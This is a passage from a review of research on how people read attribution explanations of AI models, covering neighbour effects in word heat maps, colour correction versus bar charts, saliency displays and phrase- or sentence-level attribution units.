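With SHAP scores, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, although they had no effect with random scores. A word's rating moved towards the neighbour's score if the word's own score was low, and away from it if the word's own score was medium. In the example, a dark "rude" would raise the rating of a pale "horribly" and lower the rating of a moderately coloured one, while "horribly" would have no detectable effect on "rude".

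Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because SHAP scores depend on one another. Random scores produce every combination of colours equally often. If the scores of neighbouring words are related, some combinations are common and others are rare, so the software must estimate parts of the surface from very few ratings. Scores within a phrase are plausibly related because SHAP divides the joint effect of two words between them.

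The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. The smaller number of participants could explain why the left-hand effects disappeared, but it doesn't readily explain a right-hand effect that didn't appear in the larger experiment. Both experiments suggest that neighbours matter, but the results differ on which neighbours matter and in which direction.

### Possible causes

The researchers take their psychological explanation from *The effect of global versus local processing styles on assimilation versus contrast* (Förster, Liberman and Kuschel, 2008), which reports five experiments on social judgement. The experiments used perceptual tasks, among other methods, to make people attend either to the whole of something (global processing) or to its details (local processing). Global processing produced assimilation in later judgements, and local processing produced contrast.

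Jacovi and colleagues argue that readers may process the words of a phrase as a whole, which would make "rude" seem more important beside a strongly coloured "horribly". If the neighbouring word is unrelated, readers may instead look at each word separately, and a strongly coloured neighbour would then make a word seem less important by contrast. Their experiments did not test this explanation, since they neither measured nor manipulated how participants processed the sentences.

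The account also doesn't explain why readers would treat "horribly rude" as a whole when rating "rude" but not when rating "horribly". The researchers think reading direction probably plays a part, because a reader reaches the left word first. With SHAP scores, however, the influence came from the word on the right.

The psychological finding is in doubt. Ijzerman, Ropovik and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first of the five experiments with 1,460 people at nine universities. The original researchers had objected that the materials in an earlier, failed replication did not bring the intended concept to mind, so the new study used both that replication's procedure and a revised one. The judgements in both were inconsistent with the original result. This weakens the proposed explanation for the heat-map ratings but does not affect the ratings.

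Contrast could have a simpler, visual cause. In simultaneous contrast, a patch of colour looks different depending on the colours around it. Ware (1988), in *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, asked ten people to match a small disc in the middle of a coloured surface to one of 16 colours in a key. On a grey scale, they consistently erred away from the surrounding colour. A grey-to-red scale, similar to that of a word heat map, also produced large errors, on average more than three times those with a rainbow-like scale. According to Mittelstädt, Stoffel and Keim (2014), in *Methods for Compensating Contrast Effects in Information Visualization*, people can't accurately correct for such effects even when they know about them.

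A dark "was" might therefore make "rude" look paler than it is. The effect is probably weaker in a heat map than in Ware's experiment, because a word has coloured neighbours only at its sides and a gap separates it from them. Simultaneous contrast also can't explain assimilation, or why it would matter whether two words form a phrase. Replacing the words with meaningless strings of letters could separate the causes, because visual contrast would remain while any effect of phrases should disappear.

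### The earlier effects on Wikipedia text

Jacovi and colleagues used the same data to check the findings of Schuff and colleagues on new text. With random scores, they again found significant effects of word length (F = 16.44), order of presentation (F = 22.02), capital letters (F = 3.15, p = 0.042) and grammatical role (F = 2.92). With SHAP scores, word length (F = 4.43), order (F = 6.45) and grammatical role again had significant effects. The paper also lists capital letters among the effects confirmed with SHAP scores, but the effect it reports is not significant (F = 0.35, p = 0.71).

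In the earlier experiments, grammatical role had an effect only when German participants rated words for a supposed fact-checker. It also had an effect on the Wikipedia participants, who did the same task in English. The effect therefore doesn't depend on German, and the task is a more likely cause, although the Wikipedia sentences also differ from restaurant reviews in length and content.

Sentence length had lowered ratings in both of the earlier experiments with random scores, but it had no effect in either Wikipedia experiment. A word's rank within its sentence affected ratings only with SHAP scores (p = 0.002).

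### How strong the evidence is

Neighbouring highlights affect how a word is read much less than the word's own colour does. In Jacovi and colleagues' plots for random scores, raising a word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 raises its latent score by about 5 to 6.5, while the entire surface for left neighbours in the same phrase ranges only from about 4.5 to 5.5. Changing the neighbour therefore has at most the same effect as changing the word's own score by about 0.1, which would be about half a point on the seven-point scale with the thresholds from the first English experiment. The surface for unrelated left neighbours has a smaller range, from about 4.75 to 5.35.

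The one significant surface in the SHAP experiment has a wider range, from about 2 to 4.5, but its extremes are uncertain because it is based on 36 people and unevenly spread scores.

Several of the p-values are also close to 0.05. The two experiments tested eight neighbour terms, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006. Only the effect of contrast from unrelated left neighbours with random scores (p = 0.002) would remain significant.

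The p-values may be too low. R Documentation's *Summary for a GAM fit*, part of the manual for the software that Schuff and colleagues used, warns of this problem when one term in a model contains another. Each neighbour surface includes the word's own score as a dimension, so it overlaps with the curve for the word's own colour. A small correction would hardly matter for a p-value of 0.002, but it could raise 0.038 or 0.049 above the significance threshold.

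Assimilation also depends on how the researchers define a phrase. With a much looser φ² threshold, the p-value for left neighbours in the same phrase fell to 0.015, and with a measure based on mutual information instead of φ², it rose to 0.082. With the Jaccard index, another measure of collocation, the surface ran only from about 4.95 to 5.15, a fifth of its original range. Contrast from unrelated left neighbours was more stable, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.001 under the first two alternatives and a similar range under all three.

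The number of ratings is also inconsistent. In the experiment with random scores, 64 people rated 150 words each, for a total of 9,600 ratings. The exclusions that the paper describes would leave about 8,300, but the paper reports 9,489.

Jacovi and colleagues call their study a "proof of existence" for English text, crowd workers and coloured words. They advise designers in other settings either to test for the effects or to take precautions in case they occur. The evidence is good enough to show that the effects exist in the setting studied, mainly because of the contrast from unrelated left neighbours, but not to predict how much a particular neighbour will change a particular rating.

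### Whether the results count against word-level display

The researchers also question whether explanations should continue to show scores word by word. Assimilation is the finding most relevant to this question, because if people judge "New York" as one thing, they can't read separate scores for "New" and "York" as the display intends. However, the evidence for assimilation is weaker than for contrast, and the effect changed direction between the two experiments.

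Assimilation may not always be a mistake. A model may use "New York" as a unit, and the attribution method then partly determines how the joint effect is split between the two words. A reader who rates "York" higher because "New" is dark could therefore be closer to what the model did than one who reads each colour separately. The experiment used random scores, which contain no joint effect to recover, so it can't distinguish a sensible reading from a distorted one.

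Contrast has better support but is less specific to words. Joining "horribly" and "rude" into one coloured unit would remove the boundary between them, but the unit would still sit between "was" and "to". Colouring fewer words would not remove the problem either. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* asked for more selective highlighting to reduce visual noise, but if contrast works as these results suggest, removing the colour from an unrelated neighbour would make the remaining highlight look slightly stronger.

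Jacovi and colleagues' experiments give reason to test maps that highlight units larger than a word, but they can't show whether people would read those maps more accurately, because participants saw only word-level maps.

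## Corrected colours, bar charts and other ways to draw the same scores

One remedy for a heat map that distorts the scores is to change only the drawing and keep the same scores and words. Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the colours to cancel the distortions from their first experiment, and also tried replacing the colours with bars. Bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours flattened the effect of presentation order, but new distortions appeared.

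### How the colour correction works

The correction uses the statistical model from the first English experiment, which predicts a latent score for each word. The researchers compare this prediction with the model's prediction for the same attribution score in a fixed reference context. The difference is the predicted bias:

$$b = u(s_{\text{new}}, x) - u(s_{\text{orig}}, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *u* is the model's prediction, *s*_orig is the word's attribution score, and *s*_new is its current saturation. *x* stands for the properties of the word and its sentence, and *x*_ref for those of the reference context. Each prediction is averaged over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 participants and 150 sentences in the first experiment, because participants and sentences differ.

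The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set every word's saturation to its attribution score.
2. Calculate *b* for the first word.
3. If *b* is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so lower its saturation by a small step. If *b* is negative, raise the saturation instead. Keep the result between 0 and 1.
4. Do the same for each of the other words, then start again at the first word with a smaller step.

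With 100 passes through the sentence, the step shrinks to a quarter of its original size by the 51st pass and to a ten-thousandth by the last. One pass isn't enough because a word's predicted importance also depends on its rank within the sentence, so changing one colour can change the predictions for all the other words.

Suppose "horribly" and "rude" in the waiter sentence both have a score of 0.60, and the model predicts a latent score of 6.3 for "horribly" and 5.7 for "rude", while the same score in the reference context gives 6.0. A latent difference of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.02 in saturation, so the correction would lower "horribly" to about 0.58 and raise "rude" to about 0.62. The two words would then have different colours despite their equal scores, and no colour key could convert the colours back into scores.

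The correction also depends on how many maps the reader has already seen, because ratings rose during the first experiment. The same sentence therefore gets stronger colours at the start of a session than at the end, and software using the method would have to count the maps each reader has seen.

To choose the reference context, the researchers drew 10,001 random combinations of the factors, predicted the perceived importance of a score of 0.5 in each, and took the combination with the median prediction. This combination describes a word of 24.6 characters with strongly negative sentiment, in a sentence of about four words, near the end of the session. No such word exists, but they needed only a neutral level for comparison. However, they had removed all words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so the prediction for the reference word extrapolates beyond the data.

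### A corrected review

One review in the paper reads "many thanks 2scompany ...". The model predicted that readers would overrate "thanks" and underrate the rest, especially the dots at the end. In 100 passes, the algorithm made "thanks" paler and strengthened the colours of "many", "2scompany" and the dots, which removed nearly all the predicted bias.

In other examples, the correction removed 100% of the predicted bias from "Horrible service .", 80.7% from "They are especially rude to women ." and 76.3% from the one-word review "Rubbish". Some bias can remain because a colour can't go beyond white or full red. These percentages come from the same model that made the corrections, so they show only that the algorithm did what it was designed to do. The third experiment tested whether readers would rate the words differently.

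### Why bars might work better

A bar chart gives each word a bar whose height represents its score. Here is the waiter sentence in that form, with each full block standing for 0.2:

```
1.0 |
0.8 |
0.6 |                      █       █
0.4 |                      █       █
0.2 |  ▁     █      ▁      █       █    ▁   ▂
0.0 +------------------------------------------
      The  waiter  was  horribly  rude  to  us
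```

Schuff and colleagues expected bars to have two advantages. First, bars have a visible zero and maximum. A reader can see that "rude" reaches 60% of the available height, whereas a medium red gives little idea of how much redder a word could be. Second, the bars are drawn separately from the text, so "horribly" and "rude" have identical bars even though the words differ in length.

### Plain colours, corrected colours and bars compared

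In the third experiment, every participant used all three displays, and the researchers varied the order. The correction relied on other people's ratings of random scores, but it had to work for new readers and for scores from integrated gradients.

The display affected how high the ratings were overall (F = 35.45, p < 0.0001). Compared with the plain heat map, bars lowered the latent score by 0.60 and corrected colours raised it by 1.11. With this experiment's thresholds, a word with an average rating of 4.0 in the plain map would get about 3.6 with bars and 4.8 with corrected colours, though none of these averages is the correct one.

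The next table gives the F statistics for each display, with "n.s." for effects that were not significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Plain heat map | Corrected heat map | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 283.34 | 113.93 | 321.03 |
| Word length | 4.16 | 1.39 | n.s. |
| Order of presentation | n.s. | n.s. | 15.31 |
| Rank of the score within its sentence | 2.09 | 6.81 | 6.58 |
| Word frequency | 2.32 | 7.22 | 2.70 |
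| Sentence length | n.s. | 22.44 | n.s. |
| Sentiment of the word | n.s. | 2.22 | n.s. |
| Capital letters | n.s. | 3.27 | n.s. |
| Position in the sentence | n.s. | n.s. | 0.72 |
| Grammatical role | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

The strongest result in favour of bars is that word length had no detectable effect on the ratings. The estimated curve was almost perfectly flat (p = 0.38). A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because the plain heat map received the same number of ratings and showed a clear effect (p < 0.0001).

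Rank still affected the ratings in all three displays. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to remove this effect, because readers who can see the zero and the maximum have less need to compare words with each other. The results therefore support the separate drawing area, but not the visible scale, as an advantage of bars.

The correction was less successful. The curve for order of presentation became flat, as intended, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because order had no significant effect on ratings of the plain map in this experiment either (p = 0.26). Word length still affected the ratings. Its curve changed shape, but the researchers judged it equally distorting. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters also affected ratings of the corrected map, though they had no significant effect on ratings of the plain one.

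A likely reason is that the correction compensated for effects that were no longer there. In the first experiment, people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, so the algorithm strengthens the colours in long sentences. If a new group of readers rates words the same in long and short sentences, the stronger colours create a difference. The same could happen with any factor whose effect changes between groups of readers or attribution methods.

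The correction averages over 50 people who differed greatly in how they used the scale. The researchers suggest that correcting for influences such as sentiment may require adapting to each reader, which would mean collecting that reader's ratings first.

The table contains 27 tests besides those for the attribution score, so a few entries may be chance results. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.002. The effect of sentence length with corrected colours (p < 0.0001) would still be significant, but the effects of word length with corrected colours (p = 0.021) and of order (p = 0.025) and position (p = 0.017) with bars would not.

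### Why readers may prefer the less accurate display

Bars did much worse in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, 1,000 articles in total. The software showed each abstract either as plain text or with higher attention scores marked by a darker background, darker letters, or a longer horizontal bar under the word. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were from 1 to 5.

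Bars received the lowest average ratings for every type of article compared. For systematic reviews, bars scored 1.75 and background colour 2.58. For broad syntheses, bars scored 1.57, brightness 2.12 and background colour 2.32. For randomised trials, bars scored 1.62 and brightness 2.34. For non-randomised trials, bars scored 1.63, brightness 2.03 and background colour 2.09.

The experts also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Higher numbers mean a heavier workload, except in the last column, where they mean the experts thought they had done better.

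| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour scored lowest on four of the five measures of load, and bars were the most frustrating. But the experts rated their own performance higher with bars than with background colour, and highest with no highlighting. The researchers suggest that plain text did well because the experts knew it from their usual software, while unfamiliar displays added to the load.

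These workload scores are rough because they come from only five experts. Standard deviations were mostly between 15 and 30 points, larger than most of the differences between displays. The analysis of the helpfulness ratings compared displays and article types but did not include the expert as a factor, so one or two people who strongly disliked bars could have greatly influenced the result.

The researchers had expected bars to do well because the effectiveness principle in information visualisation recommends encodings that people can read accurately, and people generally judge lengths more accurately than shades of colour. But this accuracy matters most when a reader needs to compare close scores, such as 0.60 and 0.57, and an expert sorting articles mainly needs to find the phrase that identifies the type of study. A coloured background marks the phrase itself. With bars, the reader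 has to look back and forth between the words and the marks below them, and a whole abstract requires more of this than a review of eleven words or fewer.

The experts may also have disliked the attention scores themselves. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 with every display but found no form of highlighting very helpful. If the scores didn't pick out useful words, showing them more precisely would only have made that more obvious.

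The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Schuff and colleagues tested whether irrelevant properties of a word affected its rating, while the medical study tested whether the highlights helped with a job. Bars can be the better choice for comparing individual scores but the worse choice for skimming a long text. Their effect on the accuracy of decisions is a separate question.

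### Masks, contours and heat maps on images

In a larger study on images, *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested whether the encoding changes people's judgement that a map fits an object. They divided 90 participants, 41 of them college students, equally among three displays. A mask shows only the parts of the image that score above a threshold. Contours join points with the same score, like height lines on a map. A heat map colours each point according to its score.

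Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph with the object outlined, alongside nine versions of one attribution map. The versions used the same scores and kind of display, but different thresholds or colour ranges. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object well, and could select none.

The researchers deliberately chose maps with an imperfect fit. They measured the fit with three ratios, where *S* is the highlighted region and *G* is the object:

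$$\text{object coverage}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{map precision}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

The third ratio, intersection over union (IoU), is a common automatic measure of fit, but it doesn't distinguish a map that covers too much from one that covers too little. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and the highlighted region covers 400, including 90 of the object's pixels. Object coverage is 0.90, map precision is 0.23 and IoU is 0.22. If the object instead covers 400 pixels and the highlight covers 100, of which 90 are on the object, IoU is still 0.22.

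On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks. The researchers suggest that contours and heat maps let people discount the weakly highlighted surroundings, which a mask shows as fully as the rest.

The display also mattered more as the fit improved. For each increase of 0.1 in IoU, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heat maps and 0.44 more with masks. The increases for contours and heat maps did not differ significantly, but people reported somewhat more mental effort with contours (5.6) than with heat maps (4.97).

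Two features of the design may have increased the tolerance for maps that cover too much. First, the instructions gave three criteria: the highlight should cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. Two of these favour coverage, and only one penalises excess. Second, the nine versions differed in how much they showed, and a high threshold can shrink an oversized region until it fits. Participants preferred higher thresholds for maps that covered too much and lower ones for maps that covered too little. The averages therefore reflect how many versions looked acceptable, which differs somewhat from how leniently participants judged a fixed error.

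For heat maps, the lower end of the colour range affected people's judgements most. Narrowing or widening the range around the same midpoint made little difference. Deciding which scores are too low to colour is therefore more important than deciding where the strongest colour begins.

### Sketches, boxes and overlays

A heat map on an image also depends on the picture beneath it. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) showed 176 people explanations of a system that recognises facial expressions. In the main study, each explanation appeared for 33 to 167 milliseconds, and participants then chose one of six expressions. They did better with longer viewing times for every display except a heat map shown without the photograph. At 33 milliseconds, an outline drawing and the researchers' own sketches conveyed the system's answer better than the photograph.

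The comparison favours sketches for a reason unrelated to readability. The drawing software adjusts the lines until the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted label. A sketch for "happy" can therefore look happy even if the lines that create that look had little influence on the classifier. The heat map contains no face when shown alone, as one participant in an earlier interview study complained.

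Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about chest X-rays. On a five-point scale, a box around the suspicious area scored higher than a heat map for understandability (3.67 vs. 2.73), completeness (2.91 vs. 2.03), speed (3.36 vs. 2.06) and practical use (3.55 vs. 2.42). X-rays with no explanation also scored higher than heat maps on all of these except completeness. However, the box and the heat map did not show the same attribution scores, and in the published examples they accompany different diagnoses, so the ratings may partly reflect the images.

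Clinicians also object when colour covers what they need to inspect. Two dermatologists consulted for *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that heat maps obscured the lesion and forced them to switch between two images. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to turn the heat map on and off, and many preferred to form their own opinion first. Coloured backgrounds hide much less of a text than of an X-ray, but a switch would also suit readers who want to see the words without emphasis.

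### The number of highlights, thresholds and colour scales

The simplest way to reduce clutter is to show only the highest scores. Sun keeps the top five words, reasoning that people usually attend to a few causes of an event and can hold only a few items in short-term memory. To check this choice, Sun calculated how much the highest scores reduced uncertainty about which of two behaviours a model had shown. The findings were consistent whether Sun kept three, five or nine words. The calculation supports the claim that a short list can carry much of the information, but it involved no readers, so it does not show that people understand a short list better.

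In the waiter sentence, the top three words account for 1.40 of the total score of 1.52, so hiding the other four loses little. In a long review where twenty words have nearly equal scores, showing only the top five would make the fifth word look much more important than the sixth.

*DxHF* (2025), a paper about collecting human feedback on AI-written text, cites an experiment by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. However, the highlights were meant to help people read the text, not to explain a model's decision.

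Thresholds can also make the displayed map less accurate. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared the raw scores of an attribution map with the version shown by the study's software, which applies a cut-off to the background. It measured how well each version located the regions marked in 368 reference masks. Average precision, which equals 1 for a perfect ranking of the pixels, was 0.486 for the raw scores and 0.434 for the displayed version. Tests that use only the raw scores may therefore overstate the quality of what users see.

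Zhang and colleagues limited their sketches to two levels of opacity because people in pilot tests found three or more levels less legible. Even with two levels, some participants found the fainter lines distracting.

The largest test of colour scales found no significant effect on accuracy, but the task was too hard to show which scale is easiest to read. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) asked 455 people to judge from a heat map whether an image classifier was right. Each person saw 16 images and three colour scales: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. Accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, and did not differ significantly between the scales. Participants nevertheless reported average confidence of 73%.

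The 78 participants with a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, reported less confidence and more effort than the other participants. Cividis did not remove these differences. On a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups, the difference in confidence was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with blue-white-red. This comparison between colour scales is doubtful, because with groups of 377 and 78 people, a difference of 0.46 should give a p-value below one in a billion, but the reported value is 0.0016. Far fewer people may have contributed to the Cividis result than the paper's group sizes imply.

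Besides colour, text styles such as font size and underlining are alternatives to bars. According to *DxHF*, Strobelt and colleagues found that font size was the most efficient way to highlight words. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, participants instead rated coloured letters the easiest to follow, with an average of 4.46 out of 5. Underlining averaged 4.04, a coloured background 3.96, larger letters 3.67 and bold 1.88. Participants also found underlining less distracting than larger letters or a coloured background.

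These studies tested emphasis, where a word either stands out or doesn't. Attribution scores need an encoding with many levels. Font size would have a familiar drawback here, because a long word takes up more space than a short one at the same font size.

Text brightness can show degrees of importance without adding marks to the page. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes a display that prints less important words in paler letters. In a preliminary study, people who used an interactive version answered almost one more comprehension question correctly, out of four, than people who read ordinary text. Fading helped them read because the display ranked words by their importance to the passage's meaning. With attribution scores, the same display would fade any word that didn't affect the model's output, including a "not" that the reader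 needs to notice the model's mistake.

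## Phrases, sentences and domain concepts instead of single words

Bars, corrected colours and thresholds all start from one score per word. A display can instead give one score to a phrase, a sentence or a named concept such as a symptom. One argument for larger units is that readers may judge "New York" as one thing, regardless of how its two words are coloured. Another is that a word-level heat map of a long interview contains thousands of coloured words.

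### How a phrase or sentence gets its score

Software can score a unit such as a phrase or sentence by adding up the scores of its words, or by removing the whole unit from the text and measuring the change in the model's output. The two scores can differ when the words interact.

In the waiter example, "horribly" and "rude" each raise the output by 0.40 alone and by 1.20 together. Some methods score a word by deleting it from the full sentence. Deleting "horribly" lowers the pair's contribution from 1.20 to 0.40, so "horribly" scores 0.80, as does "rude". The two scores add up to 1.60, but deleting the whole phrase lowers the output by only 1.20. The sum double-counts the extra 0.40 that comes from combining the words.

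Shapley values divide that extra effect between the two words, so each scores 0.60 and the sum matches the score of the phrase. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the two calculations agree if the groups of features are statistically independent and the model adds up a separate contribution from each group. The calculations can disagree if an effect involves words both inside and outside the phrase. Suppose the output rises by a further 0.30 only when "waiter", "horribly" and "rude" all appear. If each word has its own score, each gets a third of this effect, which gives the phrase 0.20. If the phrase is one unit, it shares the effect equally with "waiter" and gets 0.15.

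| Method | "horribly" | "rude" | Sum | Phrase as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the full sentence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Shapley values with the three-word effect | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of the individual features' Shapley values, which takes longer to compute and generally isn't a true Shapley value for the group. Putting 50 features into five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion.

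*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within each sentence instead of summing them. The two methods can rank sentences differently. The waiter sentence has a total of 1.52 and an average of 0.22. A twenty-word sentence in which every word scores 0.10 has a higher total (2.00) but a lower average (0.10).

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove whole sentences because removing single words can leave broken text such as "The waiter was horribly to us".

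However, larger units don't always give better scores. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared words and sentences as units for tracing which parts of a conversation had influenced an AI agent's output. Sentences worked better with attention scores, because averaging over a sentence smooths out the spikes that tend to occur on punctuation marks and other minor tokens. With another method, AttnTrace, word-level scores were better but took far longer to compute.

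Some tools mix units of different sizes in one explanation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first scores every sentence of a long input. When explaining a summary, the method then splits up to three of the highest-scoring sentences into phrases of at most ten words, leaves the other sentences whole, and scores the text again. The researchers asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which level of detail they preferred. Mixed units got 56.2% of the choices and sentences 43.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

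### Top sentences and top tokens as explanations

Hong and Roth (2026) compared sentences with tokens in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* by measuring simulatability, using a language model as the predictor. They made 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions in each pair were about the same passage, and three open models answered both. The method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues then found the sentence that most influenced the first answer and the most influential token within that sentence.

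Fixed templates turned these results into text. The sentence template begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and quotes the top sentence. The token template names only the top token, and a combined template gives both. GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer to the second question twice, once from the first question and answer alone and once with the explanation added. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's real answer.

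| Model explained | Top sentence | Top token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.9 | −0.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | −1.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 0.6 | 8.8 |

For Llama, naming the top sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, while naming the top token corrected 58 and made 62 wrong. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the models from 13.8 to 16.9 points. With up to three tokens, the average gain stayed below one point.

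An example from the paper suggests why tokens helped so little. The question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the top token was "Arthur", which added nothing because the predictor had already seen the answer. The top sentence also gave Woolf's nationality and profession, and described an invention of his from 1804.

The example also points to a weakness in the test, because a quoted sentence may help the predictor by supplying facts from the passage rather than by revealing anything about the model. In the paper's description, the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the predictor did not have the passage, a quoted sentence could sometimes give it the answer to the second question.

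Hong and Roth compared top sentences with random ones. For Llama, the top sentence added 16.9 points and a random sentence about 4.5, so the attribution method's choice clearly mattered. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because a sentence that answers one question may contain many facts and so be more likely than a random one to answer another.

The predictor was also sensitive to wording. The combined template quotes the same sentence as the sentence template and adds one token, which nearly halved the gain for Llama. Having a language model rephrase the evidence removed most of the gain.

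### How the result held up under other evaluation methods

Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. The top token again made almost no difference (−0.1 points), but the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. When given the top sentence, the two predictors produced the same answer in only 29% of cases.

They also trained a small student language model to imitate each of the three question-answering models. One version of the student learned from the answers alone, and another from the answers and the explanations. Both then answered the second questions without explanations. The benefit disappeared, as adding top sentences to the training changed the share of exact matches by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen.

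The training test is harder in one respect, because the student has to learn something general from the explanations, whereas GPT-5-mini could use the sentence in its prompt. A failure to learn therefore doesn't refute the original gain, but it is what one would expect if the sentences mainly supplied facts about particular passages.

Only the models' own step-by-step reasoning helped consistently in both tests. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, it added 18 to 24 points. This gain seems to come largely from information about the passage. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 19.0 points and of Mistral's own answers by 18.4. If the reasoning mainly revealed how Mistral works, it should have improved predictions of Mistral's answers more. Hong and Roth did not report the same comparison for top sentences.

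### Can a language model stand in for a reader?

The main objection to these results is that language models, rather than people, made the predictions. A model may already be able to do the task, so an explanation may help it little.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers had given to film reviews, short biographies and other texts. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have correctly predicted more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

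Explanations then changed few predictions. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor, word attributions and concept explanations produced small but statistically significant gains. Two of the other three predictors gave similar results, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

The researchers also replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor could not simply solve the task itself. The most successful concept explanation then revealed which class each label stood for, but contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

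In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-5-mini had the same prior knowledge with and without the explanation, so that knowledge alone can't produce the gain from sentences. The gain could still come from leakage, as with the hidden class names, because a quoted sentence can raise the score by supplying a missing fact. Top tokens produced no gain, but GPT-5-mini may have ignored a clue that a person would have used, so this result doesn't show that top tokens are useless to people.

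Poché and colleagues used only classification tasks and predictors with at most 15 billion parameters, and they did not compare the predictors with people. Their findings therefore may not apply to GPT-5-mini or to question answering. Hong and Roth's experiment is good evidence that a top sentence gives a language model more usable information than a top token, but weak evidence that sentence-level explanations would help people understand the model.

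### Symptoms as units in clinical interviews

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people how interpretable the explanations seemed, but did not ask them for predictions. Their system analyses interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. The interview has standard questions in 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. The software splits each transcript by matching the interviewer's words to these questions. A language model summarises each part, and a classifier labels the summaries. SHAP then scores the text, and the software averages the scores within each domain and shows each average as a bar.

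Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants, rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Word heat map | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One narrative summary | 4.08 |
| Bars for symptoms with one narrative summary | 4.32 |
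| Several narrative summaries | 4.21 |

The narratives are short paragraphs that a language model writes about an influential symptom, with a quotation from the interviewee. The four formats that contain full sentences all scored significantly higher than both word-level formats and did not differ significantly from one another. Fong and colleagues do not report that symptom bars alone scored significantly higher than the word-level formats. Symptom bars combined with a narrative had the highest average rating, but influential sentences scored almost as high. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence for showing readable text than for using symptoms as the unit of explanation.

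Five people also used a seven-point scale to rate how well each format matched their clinical reasoning. Symptom bars with a narrative averaged 6.0 and word bars averaged 2.0, but the group is too small to add much evidence.

All these ratings are opinions about the formats. Fong and colleagues did not test whether the experts could predict the classifier's output, notice its mistakes or make better assessments with its help, or measure how much they relied on it. One expert was unsure even whether the system had read the full transcript or only a summary. The questionnaire also introduced the system as more than 90% accurate and "very exciting", which could have raised the ratings in general but doesn't explain why word-level formats were rated so much lower.

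### Units that users choose themselves

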